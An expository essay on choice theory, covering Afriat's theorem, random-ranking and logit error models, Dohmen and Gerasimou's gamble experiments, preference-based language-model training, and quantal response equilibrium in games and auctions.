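An agent with a ranking takes the highest-ranked option on any menu. Seven options make 120 menus of two or more, and the agent's choices from the 21 pairs are enough to predict its choice from all of them. An agent that always picks exactly one option chooses as if it had a ranking if its choice never changes when someone removes an option it would not have taken. For example, if the commuter takes the train when she could also take the bus or a taxi, she must still take the train over the bus when there is no taxi.

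A shopper's menu contains every basket she can afford. Suppose that one week apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and she spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she could have bought it and had $2 left for more food. If she prefers more food to less, each purchase implies that she prefers the basket she bought that week to the other one. No ranking that places more food above less is consistent with both purchases.

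Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such cycles are the only obstacle to fitting a utility function to a finite list of purchases and prices. The observer looks for cycles of any length in which every basket cost no more than the one the shopper bought instead, and at least one cost less. If there are none, some utility function on which more is better fits all the purchases, and it can even have diminishing marginal utility. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) explains that the observer sees which basket the shopper bought but not whether she would have been equally happy with another. Purchases like these therefore can't refute the assumption of diminishing marginal utility, and the theory of demand doesn't need it.

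A ranking of prizes also settles some choices between gambles. Three of the gambles in an experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had these chances:

| Gamble | Nothing | €10 | €20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Gamble A gives a 90 percent chance of at least €10 and gamble B gives an 80 percent chance, while both give a 30 percent chance of €20. A therefore dominates B in the sense explained earlier, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.1 × (u(€10) − u(€0)), which is positive for anyone who prefers €10 to nothing. In general, the difference in expected utility between two gambles is a sum with one term for each step up the list of prizes. Each term is the difference in the chance of winning at least that prize, multiplied by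 the utility gained at that step. If the first gamble's chance is higher for at least one prize and lower for none, the first gamble is better whatever the sizes of the steps.

### How many people keep to a ranking

Dohmen and Gerasimou asked 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn to choose from each of 15 menus of two to four gambles five times. One of the 75 decisions counted for real money. Participants could decline to choose, but if that decision was the one that counted, they had to choose at the end and pay a fee of 50 cents or pence. This let the researchers test whether people had a complete ranking of the gambles without forcing them to act as if they did.

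Twenty-six percent of the participants made choices that fitted a single ranking in all 75 decisions, and 17 percent made choices that also fitted expected utility theory. For these figures, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated different choices from the same menu as a sign of indifference. If a participant took A three times and B twice when offered both, the researchers counted A and B as tied and checked whether a ranking with that tie fitted the participant's other choices. Of the 80 people whose choices fitted a ranking, 46 needed at least one tie.

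Counting reversals as ties excuses occasional mistakes between two options, but it can penalize people who have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles and picks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same one all five times. She would then seem to have a strict preference, which might clash with her choices from larger menus. Requiring a perfect record is also demanding, since someone with a strict ranking and a 3 percent chance of error in each decision would make all 75 without an error only about one time in ten.

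People's choices came closer to fitting a strict ranking with practice, even without feedback. The share of people whose choices fitted one rose from 34 percent in the first pass through the 15 menus to 57.5 percent in the fifth. The average number of decisions that would have to change to fit one fell from 1.45 to 0.86. Most people therefore chose roughly as a ranking predicts, but nearly three quarters of them would not fit a model that allows no errors.

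### The same error rate for every mistake

The simplest way to add errors is to assume the agent has a fixed ranking and chooses against it with the same probability every time. Camerer and Harless (1994) used this assumption in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* to compare theories of choice under risk. Earlier tests had usually counted the responses that fitted each theory and ignored any pattern among the rest. With an error rate, a theory also predicts that pattern, so researchers can calculate how probable all the data are under each theory.

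Suppose 100 people each answer two questions, all prefer the safe option in both, and the error rate is 10 percent. On average, 81 will choose safe twice, nine will switch from safe to risky, nine will switch from risky to safe, and one will choose risky twice. If many more people switch in one direction than the other, someone who accepts the constant-error model must conclude that people's preferences differ between the questions.

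That conclusion can be wrong if errors depend on utility differences. In the earlier example of the common ratio effect, a woman whose preferences satisfied independence switched from safe to risky far more often than back. Under the constant-error model, her switches would be evidence against expected utility. Both models assume only that people make mistakes, but which theory of preference those mistakes support depends on the model used.

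Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, show that the constant-error model is a random utility model in which the best option scores 1 and every other option scores 0. Order-preserving changes to the agent's utilities don't affect those scores, so the model is purely ordinal, and its choice probabilities can change only when the ranking changes. If the bus company raises the fare a cent at a time, the commuter keeps choosing the bus over walking 90 percent of the time until she is indifferent. After the next one-cent increase, she chooses the bus 10 percent of the time.

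The betting and line-length experiments found a gradual change instead. An ordinalist could allow a separate error rate for each pair of options, but the model could not predict choices between untested pairs. The constant-error model is more plausible for lapses such as pressing the wrong key, which have little to do with what is at stake. Even then, the errors have to be fairly rare. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* that frequent departures from a ranking no longer look like mistakes. An agent that takes each of two options half the time behaves just like one that is indifferent between them.

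### A new ranking for each choice

An ordinalist can explain gradual frequencies better by dropping the fixed ranking. In the random-ranking model, the agent draws a ranking from a fixed distribution each time it chooses, then takes the highest-ranked option available. The probability that it takes the train from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put the train above everything else on that menu. Block and Marschak (1959) showed in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that this model is in many cases equivalent to random utility models.

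If ties have no chance of occurring, each draw of the random terms in a random utility model gives every option a total, and these totals rank the options. The probability of a ranking is then the probability of drawing random terms that produce it. Conversely, you can turn a random-ranking model into a random utility model by giving the top option in each ranking a score of 3, the next 2, and so on. The sizes of the scores are arbitrary as long as they preserve the order.

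Take the commuter whose utilities are 3 for the train, 2 for the bus and 0 for walking, and who follows the logit rule with λ = 1. If independent Gumbel noise produces her choices, the noise puts her options in each of the six possible orders with these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| train, bus, walking | 62.13% |
| train, walking, bus | 8.41% |
| bus, train, walking | 24.72% |
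| bus, walking, train | 1.23% |
| walking, train, bus | 2.57% |
| walking, bus, train | 0.94% |

The train is above the bus in the first, second and fifth rankings, whose probabilities add up to 73.11 percent. The bus is above walking 88.08 percent of the time, and the train is above walking 95.26 percent of the time. These are exactly the logit frequencies from earlier. A random-ranking theorist can start with the table and never mention utility differences or errors. On that account, the commuter actually prefers the bus to the train on about 27 mornings out of 100, and she rarely prefers walking to the train because the rankings that put walking above the train have low probability. Gradual choice frequencies therefore don't prove that her utility is cardinal.

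The model does rule out some behaviour. She takes the train 73.11 percent of the time when her only alternative is the bus, and 70.54 percent of the time when she can also walk. The difference, 2.57 percent, is the probability that she ranks walking first, the train second and the bus last. If adding walking had raised the train's share to 75 percent, that ranking would need a probability of about −2 percent, so no random-ranking model could fit.

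Block and Marschak's general test works in the same way. For an option x and a menu D that contains it, an observer takes the probability of choosing x from D, subtracts the probabilities of choosing x from each menu that adds one option to D, adds back those for menus that add two, and so on. If the model is right, the result is the probability that x ranks above everything else in D and below everything outside it. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Block and Marschak proved that none of these numbers can be negative if a random utility model fits. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, showing that if none is negative, a suitable distribution over rankings exists.

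But more than one distribution of rankings may fit the same choice frequencies. Suppose that on half of all mornings the commuter's ranking is train, taxi, bus, walking, and on the other half it is taxi, train, walking, bus. Swapping the last two options in both rankings leaves her choice frequencies from every menu the same. The order of the bus and walking matters only when neither the train nor the taxi is available, and then she still chooses each half the time. An observer who sees only the frequencies can't tell whether she prefers the train to the taxi on the same mornings that she prefers the bus to walking. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains that theorists can sometimes restore uniqueness by restricting the kinds of preference the agent may have.

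An agent can also fit the model without being consistent over time. If the rankings train–bus–walking, bus–walking–train and walking–train–bus are equally likely, the commuter chooses the train over the bus, the bus over walking and walking over the train two thirds of the time each. This violates even weak stochastic transitivity. Ok and Tserenjigmid found that 4 of the 26 people in two earlier experiments violated it while still fitting a random-ranking model. They also imagine a politician who fits the model perfectly but whom few people would call rational, because he tosses a coin each day to decide whether to act as a firm republican or a committed socialist.

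### What could tell rankings from differences

The random-ranking model can fit anything that a tie-free random utility model fits, so a better fit cannot establish that utility differences matter. But a more restrictive model makes more precise predictions, and it gains support if they come true. Suppose an observer knows only that a commuter takes the train over the bus 73.1 percent of the time and the bus over walking 88.1 percent of the time. The random-ranking model allows any frequency from 61.2 to 100 percent for the train over walking. Every Fechnerian model requires at least 88.1 percent, and the logit rule predicts 95.3. An observed frequency close to 95 percent would support the logit rule, because most of the other frequencies that the random-ranking model allows would have counted against it.

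The same is true of the quadruple condition behind Debreu's theorem. Suppose choices among dozens of options satisfy it, so that a single set of utilities orders all the choice frequencies by the size of the utility differences. A distribution over rankings can reproduce this regularity, but nothing in the model explains why the distribution should have that form. An ordinalist would have to assume the regularity separately. This is a reason to prefer an explanation in terms of utility differences, though an ordinalist who cares only about reproducing the frequencies can still reject it.

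An experimenter could also use choices made close together to find out how long a ranking lasts, if there is one. If the logit commuter keeps one ranking for a whole morning, she will never choose in a cycle that morning, but if fresh noise affects each comparison, she will choose in a cycle in about 6 percent of triples. Cycles wouldn't show that utility is cardinal, though, because an ordinalist can say that the commuter draws a new ranking for every choice.

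Keffert and Schweizer describe gambles for which the two approaches make opposite predictions. Suppose two gambles both pay $4 half the time. Otherwise, the safer one pays $10, and the riskier one gives an even chance of $9 or $12. With the exponential utility function from the earlier table on risk aversion, anyone whose r is above 0.48 prefers the safer gamble. We can measure the strength of this preference by how much money would have to be added to the riskier gamble to make it as good. The preference is strongest when r is 0.65 and weakens at higher values, because extremely cautious people care about little except the worst outcome, which is $4 in both gambles.

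If people make errors at a constant rate, everyone with an r above 0.48 should choose the safer gamble equally often. If each person's r instead varies from one choice to the next, a form of the random-ranking model, people should choose the safer gamble more and more often as their typical r rises. If choice depends on strength of preference, the share of safer choices should peak at an r near 0.65 and then fall back towards a half as r rises further.

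The contrast is sharper if the riskier gamble's worst outcome rises by a cent, to $4.01. Extremely cautious people then prefer the riskier gamble, but only by about a cent. With a varying r, they should go from almost never taking it to almost always doing so. With money-based noise, they should take it about half the time before and after the change.

Keffert and Schweizer leave the experiment to others, and it would be hard to run with these sums. Even at its strongest, the original preference for the safer gamble is worth only about a third of a cent, so the predicted rise and fall would be too small to see. Models of risky choice are commonly required to predict that more cautious people always take the safer gamble more often whenever they rank it higher. Keffert and Schweizer's example shows that no model based on strength of preference can meet this requirement for gambles like these.

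### Recovering a ranking without an error law

An observer who wants only the ranking can avoid this dispute by assuming very little about errors. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert assume that the agent has a fixed preference and that, when it strictly prefers one option to another, it chooses the preferred option more than half the time. The error rate can be 49 percent for one pair and 1 percent for another, and it need not depend on utility differences.

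Their method selects the preference that disagrees with the fewest observed choices. It works because the agent is more likely to choose according to the true preference than a rival one wherever the two differ. If the agent errs 45 percent of the time on such pairs, then after 20 of these choices a given rival still has about a 41 percent chance of fitting them at least as well as the true preference. After 1,000, that chance is below one in a thousand.

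Chambers and colleagues need conditions on both the experiment and the preferences for the estimate to converge to the true preference as the data grow. The experimenter must draw pairs at random from the whole range of options, and exact ties must almost never come up. The agent's preferences must be complete and continuous, with no "thick" regions of indifference, so that close to any pair of options there is a pair between which the agent has a strict preference. The observer must also limit the candidates to a suitable class, such as preferences that fit expected utility with the same few prizes, because otherwise some strange preference could fit any finite set of choices perfectly, including the mistaken ones.

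An observer who assumes so little may need a very large experiment. For classes of preferences that are not too rich, the number of choices needed grows at most with the inverse square of the margin by which the true preference outperforms the alternatives. If near ties halve that margin, the observer may need four times as many choices. The observer can learn more from the same data by assuming an error law such as the logit rule, provided that the law is true.

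The assumption that the agent usually chooses correctly can also fail. If a mental shortcut usually leads people to choose a sure payment even when the gamble is better for them, this method will record a preference for the sure payment. More data will not correct the result, because people will keep making the same mistake.

An observer can recover an agent's ranking without recovering its utility function, even if the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose the observer knows the ranking perfectly from the start, but doubles the utility numbers she uses to represent it after each new choice. Each set of numbers is correct, but the numbers never converge. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show how to avoid such problems when the options are uncertain sums of money and the agent always prefers more. In the standard theories they study, an observer who recovers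 the agent's preferences over these options can also recover its utility for money. The data are still only a ranking, but ranking gambles reveals much more information than ranking prizes.

### Gambles that a ranking of prizes leaves open

Gambles A and C from the Dohmen and Gerasimou experiment show what is missing from a ranking of prizes. A gives a better chance of at least €10, by 15 percentage points, and C gives a better chance of €20, also by 15 points. The expected utility of A minus that of C is therefore

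0.15 × (u(€10) − u(€0)) − 0.15 × (u(€20) − u(€10)).

A is better if the first €10 adds more utility than the second, and C is better if it adds less. Knowing that someone prefers €20 to €10 and €10 to nothing doesn't tell us which is better for them. The experiment used seven gambles, which make 21 pairs. One gamble dominates the other in only seven of those pairs, so a theory that uses only the ranking of the prizes makes no prediction for the other 14.

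An ordinalist can ask people to rank the gambles themselves. Twenty-seven of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants chose consistently with a ranking of the seven gambles that did not fit expected utility. But an observer can predict little about an eighth gamble from such a ranking unless the new gamble dominates one of the seven or one of them dominates it. For the 53 participants who did fit expected utility, every choice limited the possible utilities of the prizes, and these limits also apply to new gambles. All but one of the 53 were averse to risk, so after seeing them make a few similar choices, an observer could have predicted that they would take A over C.

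### Trade-offs across separate questions

The same information is missing when someone has to choose between two packages of answers to separate questions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this gap affects how developers train language models. Developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more responses of the preferred kind. Improving some responses often makes others worse. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through one training run, the model did worse on 27 of them by the end.

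In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical mistake on one prompt, while model B improves the style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the correction is worth 100 units of utility to the developer and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is much better overall.

They prove that no training method that uses only which response is better on each prompt can always select the best available model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so prefer different models overall. Because their comparisons are identical, any such method must give them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

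In this proof, Whitfill and Slocum assume that developers' preferences over whole models satisfy the expected utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The value of a model is therefore a sum of utilities, one for its responses to each prompt. Each prompt's utility scale has an arbitrary zero, but all the scales share a unit. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt reveals their order on that prompt's scale but nothing about the common unit.

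The theorem is a worst-case result. If one model is better on every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it, and even when there are trade-offs, a method may often guess correctly. Some ordinal questions can also help resolve trade-offs. A developer could ask people whether they would rather have the medical correction or both improvements in style. The answer is an ordinary ranking of two packages, but it shows which way the trade-off should go because it provides the missing information about how prompts compare with one another.

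### Whether repeated comparisons fill the gap

The theorem also assumes that each comparison records the true preference. If people make errors, but fewer when the utility difference is larger, repeated comparisons carry information about the size of that difference. Developers already rely on this pattern of errors when they turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. With enough repetitions and the correct relationship between error rate and utility difference, they could put the medical correction and the improvements in style on one scale.

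Whitfill and Slocum give three replies. The first is that people nearly always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one that contains it, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The two frequencies are almost the same, although the second difference matters far more. This is a good reply, and it is even stronger when the serious mistake is hard to notice. If 99 percent of people spot the spelling mistake and prefer the other response, but only 80 percent recognise the dangerous advice, the spelling mistake counts more than three times as much under the logit rule.

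Their second reply is that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so nobody can calculate how often people prefer one to the other. This is less convincing, because a statistical model can combine evidence from similar prompts. A hundred single comparisons involving spelling mistakes may show how often people object to them. But those comparisons involve different people and different mistakes, so a frequency near 50 percent could mean either that nobody cares much or that people care a lot and disagree.

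The third reply comes from data collected by Whitfill and Slocum, who asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another and gathered more than 25,000 of these judgments. They argue that the amounts should follow a logistic distribution if the Bradley–Terry model is right, whereas the actual amounts cluster more tightly around the middle and have thinner tails. But the model assumes only that the noise in each comparison is logistic, so the utility differences between thousands of unrelated pairs of responses could have almost any distribution.

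Better evidence is that a model trained on the payments predicted new payments with an average squared error 55.92 percent lower than that of a model trained on comparisons. If the stated amounts had been pure noise, training on them should not have helped. But the test favours the first model, which was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. The second model's scores also have an arbitrary unit, so part of its error may come from the difference in scale. The result shows that people's stated payments contain systematic information that their comparisons miss, but not that this information is utility.

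Another of their experiments tested that more directly, using two models that differed on only three prompts so that people could judge which they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, a method based on stated payments selected the preferred model 90 percent of the time, and one based on comparisons did so 83 percent of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, people liked the model selected using payments at least as well as the other 92 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the model selected using comparisons. Knowing the strength of people's preferences therefore helped, but rankings alone were usually enough to identify the model they preferred.

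The benefit was smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the real data. It favoured the better of two responses 51.6 percent of the time when trained on payments and 51.1 percent when trained on comparisons. When they gave more weight to differences that people would pay more to fix, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The chatbot trained on payments did worse where the responses differed only in style, as it should if style matters less.

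### What stated payments measure

Treating payments as utility differences assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to someone whichever response she gets. This is reasonable for small sums. Friedman needed the same assumption when he proposed measuring John's taste in ice cream with bribes, but it is safer here because a better chatbot answer is unlikely to change what money is worth to her.

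A more serious problem is that nobody paid, and people often say they would pay more than they do when the money is real. If everyone doubled every amount, no trade-off would change, because only the ratios between the amounts matter. But people might exaggerate more for some prompts than for others. Someone who wants to seem responsible may overstate what they would pay to correct medical advice but not what they would pay to fix a clumsy sentence. The method would then give too much weight to the medical correction, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem for payments, which guarantees the best model given enough data, would no longer apply.

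Combining several people's answers adds the problem of comparing utilities between people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by how much they vary, on the grounds that multiplying a utility function by a constant changes nothing. That is true for one person, but the constant matters when different people's answers are combined. If Ann cares deeply about some prompts and Ben cares mildly about others, the adjustment makes their answers vary equally and treats the two as caring to the same degree. It may be a fair way to give both of them a say, but choosing it is a decision about fairness, and it doesn't measure how much each of them cares.

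Choices between packages would avoid some of these difficulties. An experimenter could offer a person a choice between correcting one medical answer and correcting a number of clumsy sentences, carry out whichever she chose, and raise the number until she switched. If she switched at 50, the medical correction would be worth about 50 times as much to her as correcting one sentence, provided that each sentence correction adds the same value whatever else is corrected. She would only have to say which package she preferred.

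## Mistakes in games

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do, so a player has to allow for their mistakes as well as her own. Even a small chance that another player will make a mistake can change which action is best. Game theorists therefore have to specify how likely each mistake is, and they disagree about whether that probability should depend on how much the mistake would reduce the player's payoff.

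### What rankings settle in a game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. If each player picks one action (a pure strategy), we can use the players' rankings of the outcomes to check whether their choices form an equilibrium. We can also use them to check whether one action dominates another, meaning it is better whatever the other players do.

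The traveller's dilemma shows how far this can go wrong. Two travellers each claim compensation for a lost item, and both receive the lower claim. The one who claimed less also gets a reward R, which the other pays. If the other traveller claims 300 cents, claiming 299 is best for any R above one cent. The same reasoning applies to lower claims, so in the only equilibrium, both make the lowest claim allowed.

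In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play this game once, with claims from 180 to 300 cents. When R was 180 cents, close to 80 percent claimed 180, as the theory predicts. When R was 5 cents, about as many claimed 300. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, but failing to undercut the other player costs much less when R is small. Against someone who claims 300, claiming 300 instead of 299 costs 179 cents when R is 180 and only 4 cents when R is 5.

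Other predictions need cardinal utilities from the start. Suppose that action M always pays 1, while T pays 3 if the other player goes left and 0 if she goes right, and B pays 0 if she goes left and 3 if she goes right. Neither T nor B dominates M, but tossing a coin between them does, because it pays 1.5 on average whatever she does. If we raise M's payoff to 2, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the coin toss no longer dominates M. A mixed equilibrium, in which players randomize with particular probabilities, also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, because players must be indifferent between the actions they mix.

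### Three kinds of mistake in one game

Roger Myerson used the following game in 1978. Two players each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| You play B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| You play C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The game has three pure equilibria, in which both players play A, both play B or both play C. Both playing C is hard to believe, because B is never worse than C and usually better. Both playing B also looks odd, since both players would prefer that they both play A.

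Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) tests an equilibrium by supposing that each player has a small chance of taking any action by mistake. The equilibrium passes if, for some pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink towards zero, each player's intended action stays best. The equilibrium in which both players choose C fails, because any chance of a mistake by the other player makes B strictly better. The equilibrium in which both choose B passes. For example, if the other player intends B but plays A and C by mistake with probability 1 percent each, A yields −0.08 on average and B yields −0.07. A becomes better only if the other player is more than twice as likely to play A by mistake as C.

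Selten allowed any pattern of mistakes, including one in which a disastrous slip is as common as a harmless one. Myerson's proper equilibrium rules this out. If one action has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times as large, and ε then shrinks to zero. Against someone who nearly always plays B, a player who slips to A loses almost nothing, while one who slips to C loses about 7. Slips to C must therefore become vanishingly rare compared with slips to A. This makes A a better choice than B, so the only proper equilibrium is for both players to choose A.

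Myerson's condition uses expected payoffs, which are cardinal, but only to rank the actions. Changing −9 to −9 million would not affect the result. C would be far more dangerous to anyone playing A, but ε would eventually become small enough to offset this.

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) modeled players who are less likely to make mistakes that lose more payoff, but who can still make mistakes in equilibrium. Each player chooses better actions more often and expects the others to do the same. Under the logit rule, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ times its expected payoff). Those expected payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, so in equilibrium the rule must return the same probabilities that were used to calculate the payoffs.

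In Myerson's game with λ = 1, both players choose A 66 percent of the time, B 34 percent of the time and C about once in 12,000 choices. With λ = 3, they choose A 94 percent of the time. But if we keep λ at 1 and divide all the payoffs by ten, they choose A and B about 39 percent of the time each, with B very slightly ahead, and C 21 percent of the time. C is now a common mistake, which makes A riskier than B. Selten's and Myerson's tests still give the same results, because dividing the payoffs by ten does not change the ranking of expected payoffs.

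### When one player's prize goes up

These ideas are easier to tell apart in matching pennies, where Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. One player always wins 80 cents and the other wins 40. Row wins the 80 cents at Top–Left and Bottom–Right, and Column wins it at the other two outcomes. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions half the time.

Suppose that Row's prize for Top–Left changes to V cents. If Column chooses Left with probability p, Row is indifferent when

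Vp + 40(1 − p) = 40p + 80(1 − p),

which gives p = 40/V. Column's own payoffs have not changed, so Column is still indifferent only if Row chooses Top half the time. A larger prize for Row therefore changes Column's equilibrium behaviour and leaves Row's the same.

Goeree and Holt tried prizes of 80, 320 and 44 cents. Each cell of the table gives the percentage choosing Top, then the percentage choosing Left. The logit column is calculated with λ = 0.05 and payoffs in cents.

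| Row's prize | Mixed equilibrium | Logit rule | Constant 15% error | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 48, 48 |
| 320 cents | 50, 12.5 | 82, 22 | 85, 15 | 96, 16 |
| 44 cents | 50, 91 | 36, 64 | 15, 85 | 8, 80 |

The mixed equilibrium predicts Column's behaviour fairly well and Row's very badly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response predicts the right direction of change for a large class of error curves. When the prize rises, Row chooses Top more often, and Column responds by choosing Left less often. If Row did not choose Top more often, Column would have no reason to choose Left less often. Top would then pay more relative to Bottom than before, so Row would choose it more often, which is a contradiction.

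However, the logit rule underestimates the size of the effect. If both players have the same λ, the rule predicts that Top is chosen at most about 85 percent of the time with the large prize and at least about 35 percent of the time with the small one, whatever the value of λ.

A constant error rate does better. If both players choose the worse action 15 percent of the time, Column picks Left at least that often. When the prize is 320 cents, Row prefers Top if Column picks Left more than 12.5 percent of the time, so Row picks Top 85 percent of the time. In effect, this is Selten's model with trembles that never shrink. The large response to Row's own prize therefore does not by itself show that errors depend on utility differences.

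Smaller changes in the prize would be a better test. With a constant 15 percent error rate, Row should choose Top half the time at every prize between about 47 and 267 cents, and 85 percent of the time above that. Under quantal response, every increase should make Top more common. Goeree and colleagues list several other matching pennies experiments in which players responded to their own payoffs, but such responses favour quantal response only when the payoff change is too small to affect choices under a constant error rate.

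The logit rule may also fail here because people were playing for the first time. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players know how often the others make each choice, which beginners may not know. A Row player who guessed that Left and Right were equally likely would expect to gain 120 cents by choosing Top when the prize is 320, and to lose 18 cents when it is 44. Nearly everyone would then make the choices that Goeree and Holt observed. In *Stochastic game theory* (1999), Goeree and Holt had already argued that explaining people's initial decisions requires relaxing the assumptions of both perfect foresight and perfect rationality.

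Beliefs may also depend on a player's role. In an experiment, Evan Friedman (2019) found that people in different roles had qualitatively different biases, although they all observed and played the same games. He argues that having the more asymmetric payoffs makes a player think more strategically. If so, giving Row a large prize may change how Row reasons as well as what Row stands to win.

In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (2002), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey added risk aversion to quantal response and fitted the results of several such games very well. Their estimates of risk aversion were similar across the games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices. But risk aversion would not help to explain why 96 percent chose Top for the 320-cent prize, because it makes 320 cents worth less relative to 80 and so weakens the reason to choose Top.

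### Cheap mistakes in auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose four bidders each know what the item is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If they all care only about average winnings, then in equilibrium each bids three quarters of her value. People in experiments usually bid more than this type of model predicts.

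Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that experimenters compared bids with the predicted bids when they should have measured how much expected payoff the bidders lost. For example, someone with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, which wins one time in eight and earns 15.6 cents on average. If she bids 50 cents too much, she still earns 13.6 cents on average, only 2 cents less. Harrison concluded that the evidence against the simple models was too weak to reject them.

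In a comment also called *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) replied that utility theory gives no grounds for calling such a loss small, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But losses can be measured in money, and an experimenter can test whether people make a mistake less often when it costs them 10 cents rather than 2. To support his argument, Harrison needs evidence of how error rates change with such losses, not just a measure of the losses.

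Cox and colleagues' objection to Harrison's use of medians is stronger. A bidder in the middle of the field has little chance of winning, so almost any bid she makes will cost her little. They quote Daniel Friedman's remark that, on Harrison's reasoning, misbehaviour would be negligible even if four or more people bid at random between zero and their own values. They also report that in one series of experiments, bidding as the risk-neutral model predicts would have earned an average of $48.42, while actual profits averaged $22.48. This comparison may overstate the cost of individual mistakes, because part of the missing profit is money that the bidders cost one another. If everyone else bids high, a bidder who lowers her bid will usually lose the auction.

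Cox and colleagues also tripled the payoffs to test whether low stakes explained the high bids, but this had no significant effect. In later experiments, they raised the payoffs as much as twentyfold, and bids moved slightly, but not significantly, further from the risk-neutral prediction. They attributed the high bids to risk aversion, because a bidder who dislikes uncertainty will pay more to improve her chance of winning.

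Low costs also don't explain why the bids are too high rather than too low. In the example, bidding 50 cents too little costs 1.4 cents, and bidding 50 cents too much costs 2 cents. If low costs were the whole explanation, we would expect slightly more low bids than high ones.

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey varied these costs directly, so that overbidding cost less in one treatment than in the other. People overbid in both, but more often where it cost less. When the researchers fitted a quantal response model, they found significant evidence of both noise and risk aversion. The flatness of the payoffs therefore affects bids, as Harrison suspected, but a model in which bidders care only about average winnings still does not account for them.

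Costs could still matter in the tripling experiment, because errors might depend on the loss as a proportion of the stakes, as in Luce's ratio rule with positive payoffs in place of strengths. Under such a rule, tripling every payoff would leave the choice probabilities unchanged, but overbidding could still be more common in auctions where it costs relatively less. Goeree and colleagues favour this kind of rule for experiments with large changes of scale. They cite work by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred.

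Cox and colleagues also argued, in a point both sides could accept, that people who care only about money should choose the best bid however little they would lose by missing it. A theory in which people make more mistakes when they have less to lose therefore has to include something else they care about, such as the effort of working out the best bid.

### Error terms that can fit anything

The success of quantal response in many experiments means less if the model could have fitted any result. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that it can fit any result in which every action has some chance, unless the errors are restricted. For any such behaviour in any finite game, there are random errors, averaging zero, that make it a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors for different actions must be independent,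 or if they must all have the same distribution. To limit what the model can fit, one has to impose both conditions at once or restrict the errors in some other way.

Even with one person and two options, errors that average zero can lead her to choose the worse option most of the time. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 2, and she judges the better one correctly. She overvalues the worse one by 2 on 90 percent of occasions and undervalues it by 18 on the other 10 percent. Her errors average zero, but she chooses the worse option 90 percent of the time because it then seems to be worth 3. A researcher who can choose which errors to assume after seeing the data could explain Row's 96 percent for Top in this way, and could have explained 4 percent just as easily.

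Goeree and colleagues answered an earlier version of this paper with regular quantal response equilibrium. Instead of describing the errors, they restrict the choice probabilities themselves with four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has some chance.
- Continuity: small changes in expected payoffs do not make the probabilities jump.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses it more often.
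- Monotonicity: the player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

These axioms rule out most behaviour without requiring the logit rule. In matching pennies with a prize of 320 cents, Row must choose Top at least half the time, and Column must choose Left between 12.5 and 50 percent of the time. Only about 19 percent of possible pairs of frequencies meet both conditions. The axioms allow about 20 percent of pairs when the prize is 44 cents, and only an even split when it is 80 cents. Goeree and Holt's results for the 44-cent and 320-cent prizes fall inside the permitted regions, and those for the 80-cent prize differ from an even split by only 2 percentage points.

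This supports the theory but shows little about the shape of the error curve. Monotonicity uses only the ranking of expected payoffs, and responsiveness requires only that mistakes become rarer, even slightly, as the advantage grows. Someone who errs 20 percent of the time over a penny and 19.9 percent of the time over $100 could satisfy every axiom.

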